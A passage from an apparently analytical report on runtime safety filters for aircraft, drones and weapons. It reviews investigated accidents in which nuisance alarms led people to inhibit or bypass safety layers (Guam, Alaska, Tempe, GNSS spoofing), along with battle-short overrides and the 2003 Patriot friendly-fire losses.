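Fourteen successes are too few to establish reliability, since a layer that failed 19 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing them. The floor was also imaginary and thousands of feet above the ground, so a small violation would have done no harm. Some tests caused rapid losses of speed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent them. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology. Even so, the flights are much better evidence than simulation that a blending layer can work on a fighter without taking all control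 from the pilot.

### A filter designed to act late

Guardrails was not designed around the Auto-GCAS nuisance criterion, which requires late, hard recoveries. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) tried to make a filter that meets this criterion but, unlike Auto-GCAS, does not simulate a recovery path every cycle.

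Their filter uses the aircraft's height above a 100-metre buffer, its rate of climb and its vertical acceleration. In simplified form, it requires that

vertical acceleration + 2k × rate of climb + k² × height above the buffer ≥ 0.

If the pilot's command satisfies this rule, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest pitch command that does. In a steady dive with rate of descent D, the vertical acceleration is zero and the rate of climb is −D, so the filter first intervenes at a height of 2D/k above the buffer.

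A fixed k cannot suit every dive. The table shows the simplified rule applied to the three dives from the Auto-GCAS example, at 250 metres per second. Time available is measured for a 5 g pull that just clears the buffer.

| Dive angle | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3.4 seconds available: too early | 1.4 seconds available: acceptable |
| 30° | 2.3 seconds available: too early | 0.3 seconds available: acceptable |
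| 60° | 0.3 seconds available: acceptable | Too late |

Altunkaya and Özkol therefore made the filter adaptive. Before flight, a computer searches for the best settings for about 250 combinations of pitch, bank and airspeed. The search favours settings that produce strong, continuous pull-ups whose lowest point is close to the buffer. In flight, the filter looks up the settings for the current conditions. A second filter limits the pull-up so it does not stall or overstress the aircraft.

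The design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives from random starting conditions. The one failure began at 1,121 metres in a 65-degree dive at 330 metres per second, with the aircraft banked more than 90 degrees. By the formula used earlier, the aircraft would lose about 800 metres in a 9 g pull. It was falling at almost 300 metres per second, so it had about one second to roll upright and build up the pull, and probably no design could have saved it.

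The lowest point of the recoveries averaged 100 metres, the same as the height of the buffer, which is good evidence that the filter did not usually act too early. The evidence that the pull-ups had the right form is weaker. Altunkaya and Özkol compared the shape of each command with an ideal one, using a method that ignores timing and strength. They judged the average score satisfactory because it was similar to the score from one of their earlier simulations.

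Real flying would be a harder test. Every random run began in a dive over flat ground, so none could reveal false activations during ordinary flight. The separate terrain tests used smooth artificial hills, and the filter looked only 750 metres ahead, or three seconds at 250 metres per second. No real pilot took part. In the one scenario where a simulated pilot kept pushing the nose down, the filter's pitch commands chattered rapidly. Altunkaya and Özkol argue that nobody can expect a nuisance-free intervention when the pilot insists on flying into the ground. That is fair, but the chatter, together with the bouncing on the X-62A, suggests that newer filters have not eliminated the stutter that switching layers produce when an operator keeps pressing against a limit.

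### When the position data is wrong

All these layers need to know where the vehicle is, and in war an enemy may jam or falsify satellite navigation. A layer that allows for large position errors will be too cautious when the signal is good. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in simulated delivery drone traffic.

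Each run had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. A controller trained by trial and error kept them apart by commanding each drone once a second to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Any two drones passing within 100 metres counted as a near-collision. The simulation then distorted the reported positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 metres per second, always in the way that best hid the danger.

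Zongo and Wei compared two remedies, an action filter and an observation filter. Both first work out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. The action filter, like the other filters in this section, then overrides any command that fails a safety check in that situation. The observation filter instead gives this worst case to the learned controller, which chooses its own response.

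The action filter did not measurably improve safety. At its most pessimistic setting, with a good signal, it overrode almost every command without reducing near-collisions. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter checking safety only one second ahead, so that its overrides disrupted the longer sequences of speed changes the controller had learned for resolving conflicts. They caution that the result may not apply to filters trained together with the controller, or to vehicles that can make finer adjustments.

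The observation filter cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02 across all levels of signal quality, and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. But when the signal was perfect, near-collisions rose from 0.02 per run to 0.08. With 100 runs per setting, that is two near-collisions without the filter and eight with it, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in nine. A real increase is still plausible, because the filter was making drones react to dangers that did not exist.

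The result also depended on how much error the filter allowed for. A filter that allowed for too little hardly helped once the signal had moderately degraded, but with one that allowed for the maximum, drones with a good signal had more near-collisions than they did without a filter. Cautious drones also slow down earlier and more often, but Zongo and Wei did not measure how much this affected flight time.

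If the filter really does increase near-collisions when the signal is good, leaving it on all the time could do more harm than good. It prevented 0.30 near-collisions per run at a medium level of distortion but added 0.06 per run when the signal was perfect. Keeping it on permanently would therefore reduce near-collisions overall only if that distortion occurred in more than about one run in six. An operator who rarely encounters jamming would have a sound reason to switch the filter off, but might not turn it back on in time when jamming began.

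The observation filter also gives up the formal guarantee of a runtime safety layer. It has no backup, so if the learned controller responds badly to the corrected observations, nothing overrides it. Zongo and Wei note that a regulator who requires proof might still prefer the action filter, despite its poor results. An air force would face the same choice between a filter it can certify and one that prevented more collisions in simulation.

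## Four cases in which false alarms led people to inhibit a safety layer

An operator who switches off a filter in quiet conditions may not switch it back on in time. This has happened with real warning systems, sometimes fatally. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the first three cases below after people died. The fourth involves airliners that fly near conflict zones. Most of these systems only warn, so they are weaker than a layer like Auto-GCAS that takes the controls, but a fighter squadron would recognise many of the reasons people had for inhibiting them.

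### Guam, 1997

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 arriving from Seoul, hit a hill about three miles southwest of Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the captain had to descend in steps. He went below two of the minimum altitudes too soon, according to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

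Guam's air traffic radar had a safety layer called a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. The controller must then warn the crew. The system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Because it was producing so many false alerts, staff prepared new settings in March 1993 that inhibited it within 54 nautical miles. The settings took effect in February 1995 and left a ring one nautical mile wide, or 3.6 per cent of the original area. Guam is only about 30 miles long, so the ring was far out to sea, away from any high ground.

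The Guam facility submitted the change, and a regional office of the FAA, which runs US air traffic control, approved it. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to use the settings until they found a better solution. But nobody documented the agreement, and the FAA could not later explain the specific reasons for the change. FAA rules allowed temporary inhibition and called for a brief written report each time.

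The FAA then had several chances to notice that the temporary measure had become permanent. An evaluation team saw the inhibition in July 1995 but listed it as "informational", so nobody had to act on it. The team also wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but investigators never found one. New software in April 1996 kept the same settings, and a second evaluation a year later did not mention them.

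The NTSB had already raised this problem with the FAA. In 1989, an airliner approaching Kansas City hit transmission cables inside an area where the warning was inhibited to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, the FAA issued guidance, and the NTSB closed the matter in January 1994. That month, the FAA's technical centre delivered the modified software to Guam. After another crash in 1994, the FAA reviewed the warning's settings at 190 sites. According to FAA records, the review covered Guam in July 1995, but the inhibition remained in place afterwards.

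To find out whether the warning could have saved Flight 801, investigators simulated the approach with the original settings. The alarm would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact. The aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had abandoned the landing with 12 seconds left. The NTSB concluded that the roughly 52 seconds in between were enough for the radar controller to notice the alarm and call the control tower, and for the tower to call the aircraft.

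That was probably enough time, but it is less certain that everyone would have used it. The radar controller had stopped watching the flight after handing it over to the tower. He apparently missed a simpler, silent version of the warning, which appeared on another display six seconds before impact and stayed on for at least 23 seconds afterwards. The inhibited version, however, would also have sounded an alarm. When the cockpit's own warning system called out "sink rate" nine seconds before impact, the first officer answered "sink rate okay". The crew might have found a controller's voice harder to dismiss, especially with more time left.

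The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It listed the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning and failure to manage the system as contributing factors. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a web page about the crash, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns". This wording is milder but fair, since the controllers no longer found the warning useful.

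The FAA adjusted the warning's settings and restored it 17 days after the crash. It still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes, while work continued to reduce them. A tolerable setting between the original flood of alerts and almost no warning had therefore been available all along, but staff did not have a strong enough reason to look for it until the crash.

Checks elsewhere found more problems. A test flight revealed an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about. At two other facilities, staff had misread confusing instructions and set the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low. At Guam, the tower controllers, who talk to landing aircraft, got no audible alarm until October 1999, although an FAA representative had told the NTSB a month earlier that they already had one.

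### Alaska, 2015 and 2016

Small commercial aircraft in Alaska often fly beneath low cloud. By day, if the pilot can see well enough, the rules allow them to fly as low as 500 feet above the ground. But the terrain warning system that many of them must carry gives warnings below 700 feet in cruising flight. A pilot flying legally at 600 feet may therefore hear warnings almost continuously, and can inhibit them with a switch.

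On 25 June 2015, a Promech Air floatplane on a sightseeing trip near Ketchikan flew into a mountain, killing the pilot and eight cruise-ship passengers. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc* (2017) concludes that, in poor visibility, the pilot lost track of where he was. He may have mistaken one mountain for a similar one further along the route and turned too early. The aircraft then flew nearly level toward higher ground for about 30 seconds, and he pulled up only in the last two seconds.

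Investigators found the warning switch at "inhibit", and a passenger's photograph showed it there during the flight. The pilot had either inhibited the alerts himself or not checked that they were on. Other Promech pilots said they sometimes inhibited the alerts because sightseeing near terrain and landing on water set them off so often. The FAA had provided this equipment free to local operators to improve safety. In a survey, the operators had named terrain awareness as the most important safety benefit they expected from it.

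Fifteen months later, on 2 October 2016, a Cessna 208B operated by Hageland Aviation as Ravn Connect Flight 3153 hit a ridge near Togiak. The crash killed both pilots and their only passenger. The aircraft had flown most of the way at 500 to 700 feet above the ground, then climbed as it neared the mountains and probably entered cloud.

The equipment's manufacturer simulated the warnings along an estimated flight path. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018) reports that the system would have sounded "pull up" for most of the flight. Near the ridge, it would have given a caution 46 seconds before impact and another "pull up" warning starting at 36 seconds, which the NTSB considered enough time to escape.

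The evidence that this crew had inhibited the alerts is indirect. The crash destroyed the memory chip that could have shown whether they did. The switch was in the normal position, though the impact could have moved it. The NTSB judged that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts for most or all of the flight, because otherwise they would have heard warnings for most of 24 minutes. Hageland's pilots also inhibited the alerts routinely, and a second crew that took off two minutes later on a similar route had done so. "They had to inhibit it," NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said of the pilots, according to infotel.ca.

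Leaving the system on might not have saved the crew either, because the final warning would have used the same words they had already been hearing for most of the flight, when nothing was wrong. For the system to be useful in the last 36 seconds, it would have had to stay silent for most of the flight before then.

Hageland had no written policy on the switch. Its chief pilot told the NTSB hearing that pilots could inhibit the alerts when they could see they would not hit anything. She said there was nothing "inherently unsafe" about flying at 500 feet, and that cloud in Alaska often left no room to fly higher. Raising Hageland's minimum would not help the hundreds of other operators with the same mismatch between their equipment and the rules.

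She had a point about the mismatch. The NTSB replied, in effect, that pilots crash some time after they inhibit the alerts. In this accident and similar ones, the crews could see the ground when they inhibited the alerts, so each decision was reasonable at the time. The alerts were still off when visibility later worsened and the aircraft hit the ground.

The design of the switch made this likely. Once pressed, it stayed in until somebody pressed it again, and Hageland gave no guidance on when to do that. One pilot used the descent checklist as a reminder, although it did not mention the switch. Another waited until after landing. A check airman, a senior pilot who assesses others, told colleagues to keep a hand beside the switch until they had passed the terrain. She also thought she might once have boarded an aircraft with the alerts already off.

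A bright white light came on when the alerts were off, and the chief pilot called it "very, very difficult to ignore". The NTSB was less confident, because pilots who see a light on most flights may stop noticing it. The manufacturer recommended a self-test before every flight, which included checking the switch, but Hageland required one only before the first flight of the day.

The crew could have avoided the nuisance alerts by flying higher. On the previous leg that morning, they had flown between the same two villages at 4,500 feet. The Hageland employee who shared responsibility for releasing the flight had first suggested flying on instruments, which would have kept them well above the terrain. The captain preferred to fly visually, as the rules allowed. A colleague explained that instrument clearances on that route could be slow and awkward to get. Poor radio coverage contributed to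 this difficulty, so it was one reason pilots flew low enough to get constant alerts.

Hageland had an earlier crash at Saint Mary's in November 2013. According to the NTSB, data from that aircraft's warning unit showed that pilots had inhibited the alerts for 9,277 of its 12,206 operating hours, or 76 per cent. If danger arose equally often in every hour, the system's availability on demand was 24 per cent. The true figure was probably lower, because pilots had most reason to inhibit the alerts when flying low, which is also when they were most likely to hit something.

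The NTSB blamed the Promech crash on the pilot's decision to fly on into cloud and a company culture that tolerated hazardous weather. It did not include the inhibited alerts in the probable cause, but it found separately that nuisance alerts, and the inhibiting they led to, prevented the system from protecting aircraft that often fly this low. In the Hageland case, the NTSB listed the routine inhibition first among the contributing factors, although the evidence that the alerts were off was weaker. It probably did so because Hageland's managers knew about the practice and allowed it.

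The FAA has since lowered the alert height to 500 feet for new models of this equipment manufactured from 31 August 2017. This helps a pilot flying at 600 feet but hardly helps one at 500, where a slight descent or a low rise in the ground is enough to set off a warning. Hageland added a step to its landing checklist to turn the alerts back on, and the NTSB recommended that manual inhibition no longer last indefinitely.

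Operators could also ask the FAA for an exemption from the rule that required the equipment, but by February 2018 none had. An application would have forced an operator to justify flying without the protection and let the FAA assess the risk, while the switch gave pilots nearly the same relief without any paperwork.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

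The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software erased the history of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

For the next second, the car held off braking. Uber's engineers knew that the software sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and they worried that it would brake or swerve violently for no reason, so they had added a one-second delay called "action suppression". During the delay, the software would check the hazard or the operator could take over. Afterward, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow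 down gradually. When the delay ended, only 0.2 seconds were left before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour and covered about 19 metres during that second. A vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², like the truck in the earlier example, needs 23 metres to stop from that speed, which is roughly how far away Herzberg was when the software recognised the danger. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so immediate hard braking might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have been moving much more slowly on impact.

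A one-second delay does little harm when the software recognises a danger five seconds ahead, but it can be disastrous when recognition comes late, which was a known weakness of this kind of immature software. The delay also applied regardless of how serious the possible collision was. Under the decision rule for rare dangers, even weak evidence of a person in the road can justify hard braking, because an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than hitting someone.

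The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Uber was concerned that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. False alarms were not the reason. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the simulations suggest that the disabled layer mattered more than the delay.

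The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one the previous autumn, so the operator was alone. The software gave no alert during the one-second delay, even though the delay was partly meant to let a human take over.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the main contributing factor. The probable cause does not include the delay or the disabled Volvo system, but in separate findings the NTSB criticised the rule against hard braking when a collision was unavoidable. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by disabling the Volvo's protection without fully replacing it. Uber later dropped the delay and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving.

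### Fake satellite signals since 2023

Nobody wanted the false alarms at Guam, in Alaska and in Tempe. Since 2023, crews flying near the Middle East, the Black Sea and other conflict zones have had false alarms caused by spoofing, in which someone transmits fake satellite-navigation signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Much of the spoofing is probably meant to misdirect drones and missiles, but airliners pick up the same signals.

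An airliner's terrain warning system checks for terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map. If a fake signal makes the aircraft appear to be next to a mountain, or much lower than it is, the system may issue a "pull up" warning even at a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet. The receiver can also keep malfunctioning after the aircraft has left the area of the fake signal, so a false warning may come hours later, during the descent.

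OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight-operations staff, reported that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. Only some of these flights had false terrain warnings, but a crew that regularly flies through an area with spoofing could easily hear more false warnings in a month than most pilots used to hear in a career.

In cruise, the crew can recognise the warning as false at once, as the air traffic controllers in the cry-wolf field study could. The crew can also inhibit the look-ahead function and keep the older part of the system, which measures height above the ground directly by radio and does not need satellites. But this part measures only the height above the ground beneath the aircraft, so it may give very little notice of a steep slope ahead. Engineers added the look-ahead function largely for this reason.

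The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have both warned operators that interference can disrupt terrain warnings. Telling crews how to respond is harder. Pilots learn to obey "pull up" immediately, especially at night or in cloud, because questioning a true warning can kill everyone on board. A crew that inhibits the look-ahead function in cruise has to remember to restore it before descending, like the pilots in Alaska. If the receiver is still giving wrong data by then, restoring the function may cause a false warning near the ground, where ignoring a warning or climbing suddenly is most dangerous.

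Extra satellite receivers would not solve the problem, because every receiver on the aircraft picks up the same fake signal, and a vote among channels fails when they share a cause of error. A comparison with the aircraft's inertial navigation, which tracks movement without outside signals, can expose a position that suddenly jumps by a hundred miles, though a spoofer who shifts the position slowly is harder to detect. When the two positions disagree, the system could inhibit its own look-ahead function and alert the crew, then restore the function once the positions agree again.

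In June 2025, EASA and the airlines' association IATA published a joint plan that includes support for technology to reduce false terrain warnings and help receivers recover faster, and for keeping enough ground-based navigation aids as a backup. Until that technology is widespread, crews have to rely on procedures.

For armed forces, the spoofing case is the most worrying of the four. An enemy who can cause false activations may annoy crews into turning off a safety layer themselves, without having to defeat it technically. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake, but the same risk applies to any sensor that an enemy can deceive. The false activation rate measured in peacetime would then be a poor predictor of the rate in war, which the enemy could partly control.

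### Who decided, and what took the layer's place

| Case | Who weakened the layer | Record of the change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | Local FAA staff, with regional approval | Settings in the software, but no record of the agreement and no notice to pilots that investigators could find | Controllers watching the radar |
| Promech | The pilot, or someone before him | None beyond the position of the switch | The pilot's view and a terrain display |
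| Hageland | Probably the crew, with the company's unwritten permission | None | The crew's view and an advisory terrain display |
| Tempe | Uber's engineers and managers | Part of the software and vehicle design | One human operator |
| Spoofing | The flight crew, sometimes following company procedure | Depends on the airline | Radio-based warnings and minimum safe altitudes |

At Guam, a regional office had agreed to the change and an evaluation team had recorded it, but nobody was responsible for reversing it. Formal approval made the decision no safer than the pilots' informal ones in Alaska. There, the switch position in the Promech aircraft and a light in the Hageland one at least showed the next pilot that the alerts were off.

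In the fatal cases, the main substitute for the inhibited layer was a person's attention. At Guam, the controller had stopped watching the flight. In Alaska, the pilots were looking for mountains that cloud then hid, and in Tempe the operator was using a phone. Each layer existed because people in those positions sometimes fail to notice danger, so relying on them instead added no independent protection.

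Investigators examined Guam, Alaska and Tempe because people had died there, so these cases cannot show how dangerous inhibiting a layer usually is. Guam's warning was off for two and a half years before Flight 801 crashed, and the Saint Mary's aircraft flew more than 9,000 hours with its alerts inhibited. The inhibited area at Florence was found only because the Guam crash prompted a test flight. At Aspen, Colorado, the FAA left the warning out of service because of false alerts in the mountains and told pilots it had done so. The NTSB mentions this only in a footnote.

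Investigators may also undercount inhibited layers, because crashes can destroy memory chips and move switches. A fair estimate of the risk would need records of switch positions from ordinary flights, most of which end safely and are never investigated.

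## How combat and urgency lead commanders to loosen or bypass safety layers

Controllers on Guam and pilots in Alaska inhibited warnings that kept interrupting routine work. In combat, an interruption can get people killed, so armed forces design some equipment to let users override its safety limits during a fight. They have also relaxed other checks without planning to in advance, usually because a threat seemed to leave no time for them.

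### Battle short, an override built in on purpose

A battle short is a switch that keeps military equipment running when a safety cut-out would normally stop it. The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) define it as a way to bypass the normal interlocks on mission-critical equipment "during battle conditions". These interlocks cut the power when somebody opens an access door or removes a cover. On some equipment the battle short also overrides cut-outs for internal faults.

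A cut-out is a very simple runtime safety layer. On a generator, the monitor might be a temperature sensor, and the backup is to turn the machine off. That is a good backup in a depot, but if the generator powers an air-defence radar during an attack, turning it off may save the machine while exposing everyone the radar was protecting.

Safety engineers accept that what counts as safe depends on the mission. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk for the "operational mode and environment". In its example, armed weapons are unsafe in storage and transport but safe, "except to the enemy", during an attack.

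A battle short overrides only some faults. *TM 9-6115-668-13*, a US Army generator manual, divides faults into two groups. In battle-short mode, a fault in the first group no longer opens the main contactor, the heavy switch that connects the generator to whatever it powers, but a fault in the second group still cuts the output. The wiring fixes this division, so a soldier under fire decides only whether to turn the mode on.

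Under the Department of Defense guidelines, a battle short should leave "catastrophic fault" interlocks working. Similarly, designers may let maintenance staff bypass the interlock on a door that exposes up to 500 volts, but not one that exposes more. The guidelines are only advice, and the handbook's opening pages state that a contractor need not comply if somebody cites it as a requirement.

The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, which covers weapons and other systems run by software, prohibits designs that let anyone circumvent an unsafe condition the system has detected. It makes an exception where a system needs a battle short, a combat override. Engineers must identify in advance which conditions the battle short can safely override and analyse each one, and nobody should be able to activate it by accident or without authorisation.

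The decision is therefore split between development and battle. During development, engineers determine what the switch covers and officials accept the remaining risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, and related acquisition rules, the more serious the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it, and a representative of the future users must agree to the most serious risks. In battle, a commander or operator decides only when to use the switch. At Guam and in Alaska, by contrast, the people who wanted relief from the alarms also decided how much protection to give up, and nobody had analysed the result.

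Uncrewed systems make it harder to decide who may authorise an override. The Department of Defense safety guide calls the controller an "authorized entity" because the controller of a future system may not be human. If a battle short accepted commands from any authorised entity, another machine could activate it. The software handbook already prohibits computers from controlling overrides of maintenance interlocks, and designers could apply the same rule to a battle short.

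The idea fits a generator better than an aircraft. An overheating generator will often keep running for a while, and its operator can watch the temperature and reconsider. An F-16 that has passed the last moment for recovery will hit the ground, and the pilot gains nothing from having overridden Auto-GCAS. The reduced-protection mode that Auto-GCAS has for low flying is a closer equivalent, because designers worked out beforehand how much buffer to remove.

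### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is the best-documented case of wartime pressure on a safety check for an automated weapon. Its radar detects objects, its software classifies them as aircraft or types of missile, and its launchers fire interceptors. An operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

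Patriot had no runtime safety layer in the strict sense of a separate monitor and a verified backup. The operator did that job. If the operator was unsure, distracted or slow, the system would therefore launch in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and a contractor's engineer told him that its rules for automatic engagement came from Safeguard. Little else flies at the edge of space, and in a nuclear war almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and the situation is harder to interpret.

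Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules could not handle ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode. The designers had kept it because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because they could not approve each step of an interception in time. Ignoring air resistance, a missile that travels 150 kilometres on the most efficient path is in flight for about three minutes, and radar can detect it for only part of that time. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army was very pleased with the system after the war.

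According to Hawley, the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In a 1992 paper, he warned of trouble if crews kept relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect. The emergency use of 1991 became normal practice by 2003 without anyone having to bypass a safety rule, even though the conditions that had justified the original caution stayed the same.

The Army also had more direct warnings. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying objects. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and tactics never covered it. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and their culture, in words Hawley quotes, emphasised "trusting the system without question".

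Training made it harder for operators to catch such a mistake. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that for 12 years the officers who controlled engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

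During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned only to stop ballistic missiles, but their crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. On 23 March, a battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Given that classification, the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire.

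The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, identified three broad failings in Patriot's war:

- The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. Exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link even to its own battalion headquarters.
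- The operating procedures were largely automatic and taught operators to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, some 4,500 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties, which is a low error rate by most standards. Because some 60 Patriot units were watching, the Defense Science Board estimated that the opportunities for a mistake ran into the millions. But US units made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the total. With only nine real missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of no more than about one in 450,000 sorties to reduce that share to 1 per cent.

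Patriot did its main job well. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board also called these missiles fairly slow, and they did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. Still, a commander in March 2003 had good reason to keep a defence that was stopping missiles, even after it had killed two allied airmen.

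### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado loss, according to Hawley, commanders compromised by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. The system could still detect and classify a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a second look before each shot. The table shows what would happen under this arrangement when the software identified an incoming missile.

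| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

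The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that hits its target directly and steers with its own seeker at the end of its flight. While searching for a ballistic missile, it found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

The standby order added a check, but it also made bringing a launcher to ready dangerous. This had been a routine preparation, and under the order it became the last step before a launch, although its name still suggested preparation. In semi-automatic mode, the same command would have given the director what he wanted, a loaded launcher held until a decision to fire. Commanders probably preferred standby because it kept the speed of the automatic mode once they had decided to fire, but that speed also left the director little time to notice his mistake.

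Four years later, the Pentagon's guide for unmanned systems listed preventing "hazardous system mode combinations or transitions" among its design principles. The improvised arrangement of 2003 was such a combination. Each setting was reasonable by itself, but the people who combined them were fighting a war and had no chance to test the result.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because, in his view, the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. The board also criticized the Army. Hawley reports that it considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

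*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot losses as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents that look like operator error. Another case is the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker in 2017, in which ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. If this argument is right, punishing the operator will not remove the conditions that led to the mistake.

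### From too much freedom to almost none

After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. That approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". No unit fired again during the campaign, and luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

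In about ten days, Patriot went from firing unless somebody objected to hardly being able to fire at all. The first setting allowed faster firing at the risk of false engagements, and the last prevented false engagements but gave up most of the protection against missiles. A better way to tell friend from foe could have reduced both false engagements and missed missiles, but commanders could not build one during the campaign, and the only thing they could change quickly was who had permission to fire and when.

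Afterwards the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification of friendly aircraft and measures such as protected corridors for aircraft returning to base. The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to hardware, software and tactics. Writing in 2017, Hawley agreed that things had improved. Commanders now accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors taught crews how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests whenever events departed from the script, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

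Hawley is not a neutral witness, because the losses vindicated a warning that the Army had ignored. The board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check its account of the engagements in detail. But Hawley and the board agree on the main point, that crews had relied on automatic operation in conditions that did not suit it. The board reached this conclusion after separate briefings from the Army, the Air Force, the manufacturer and others.

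The case also gives reason to doubt that human approval can replace a technical safety layer. Pentagon rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

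### What Pentagon policy now permits

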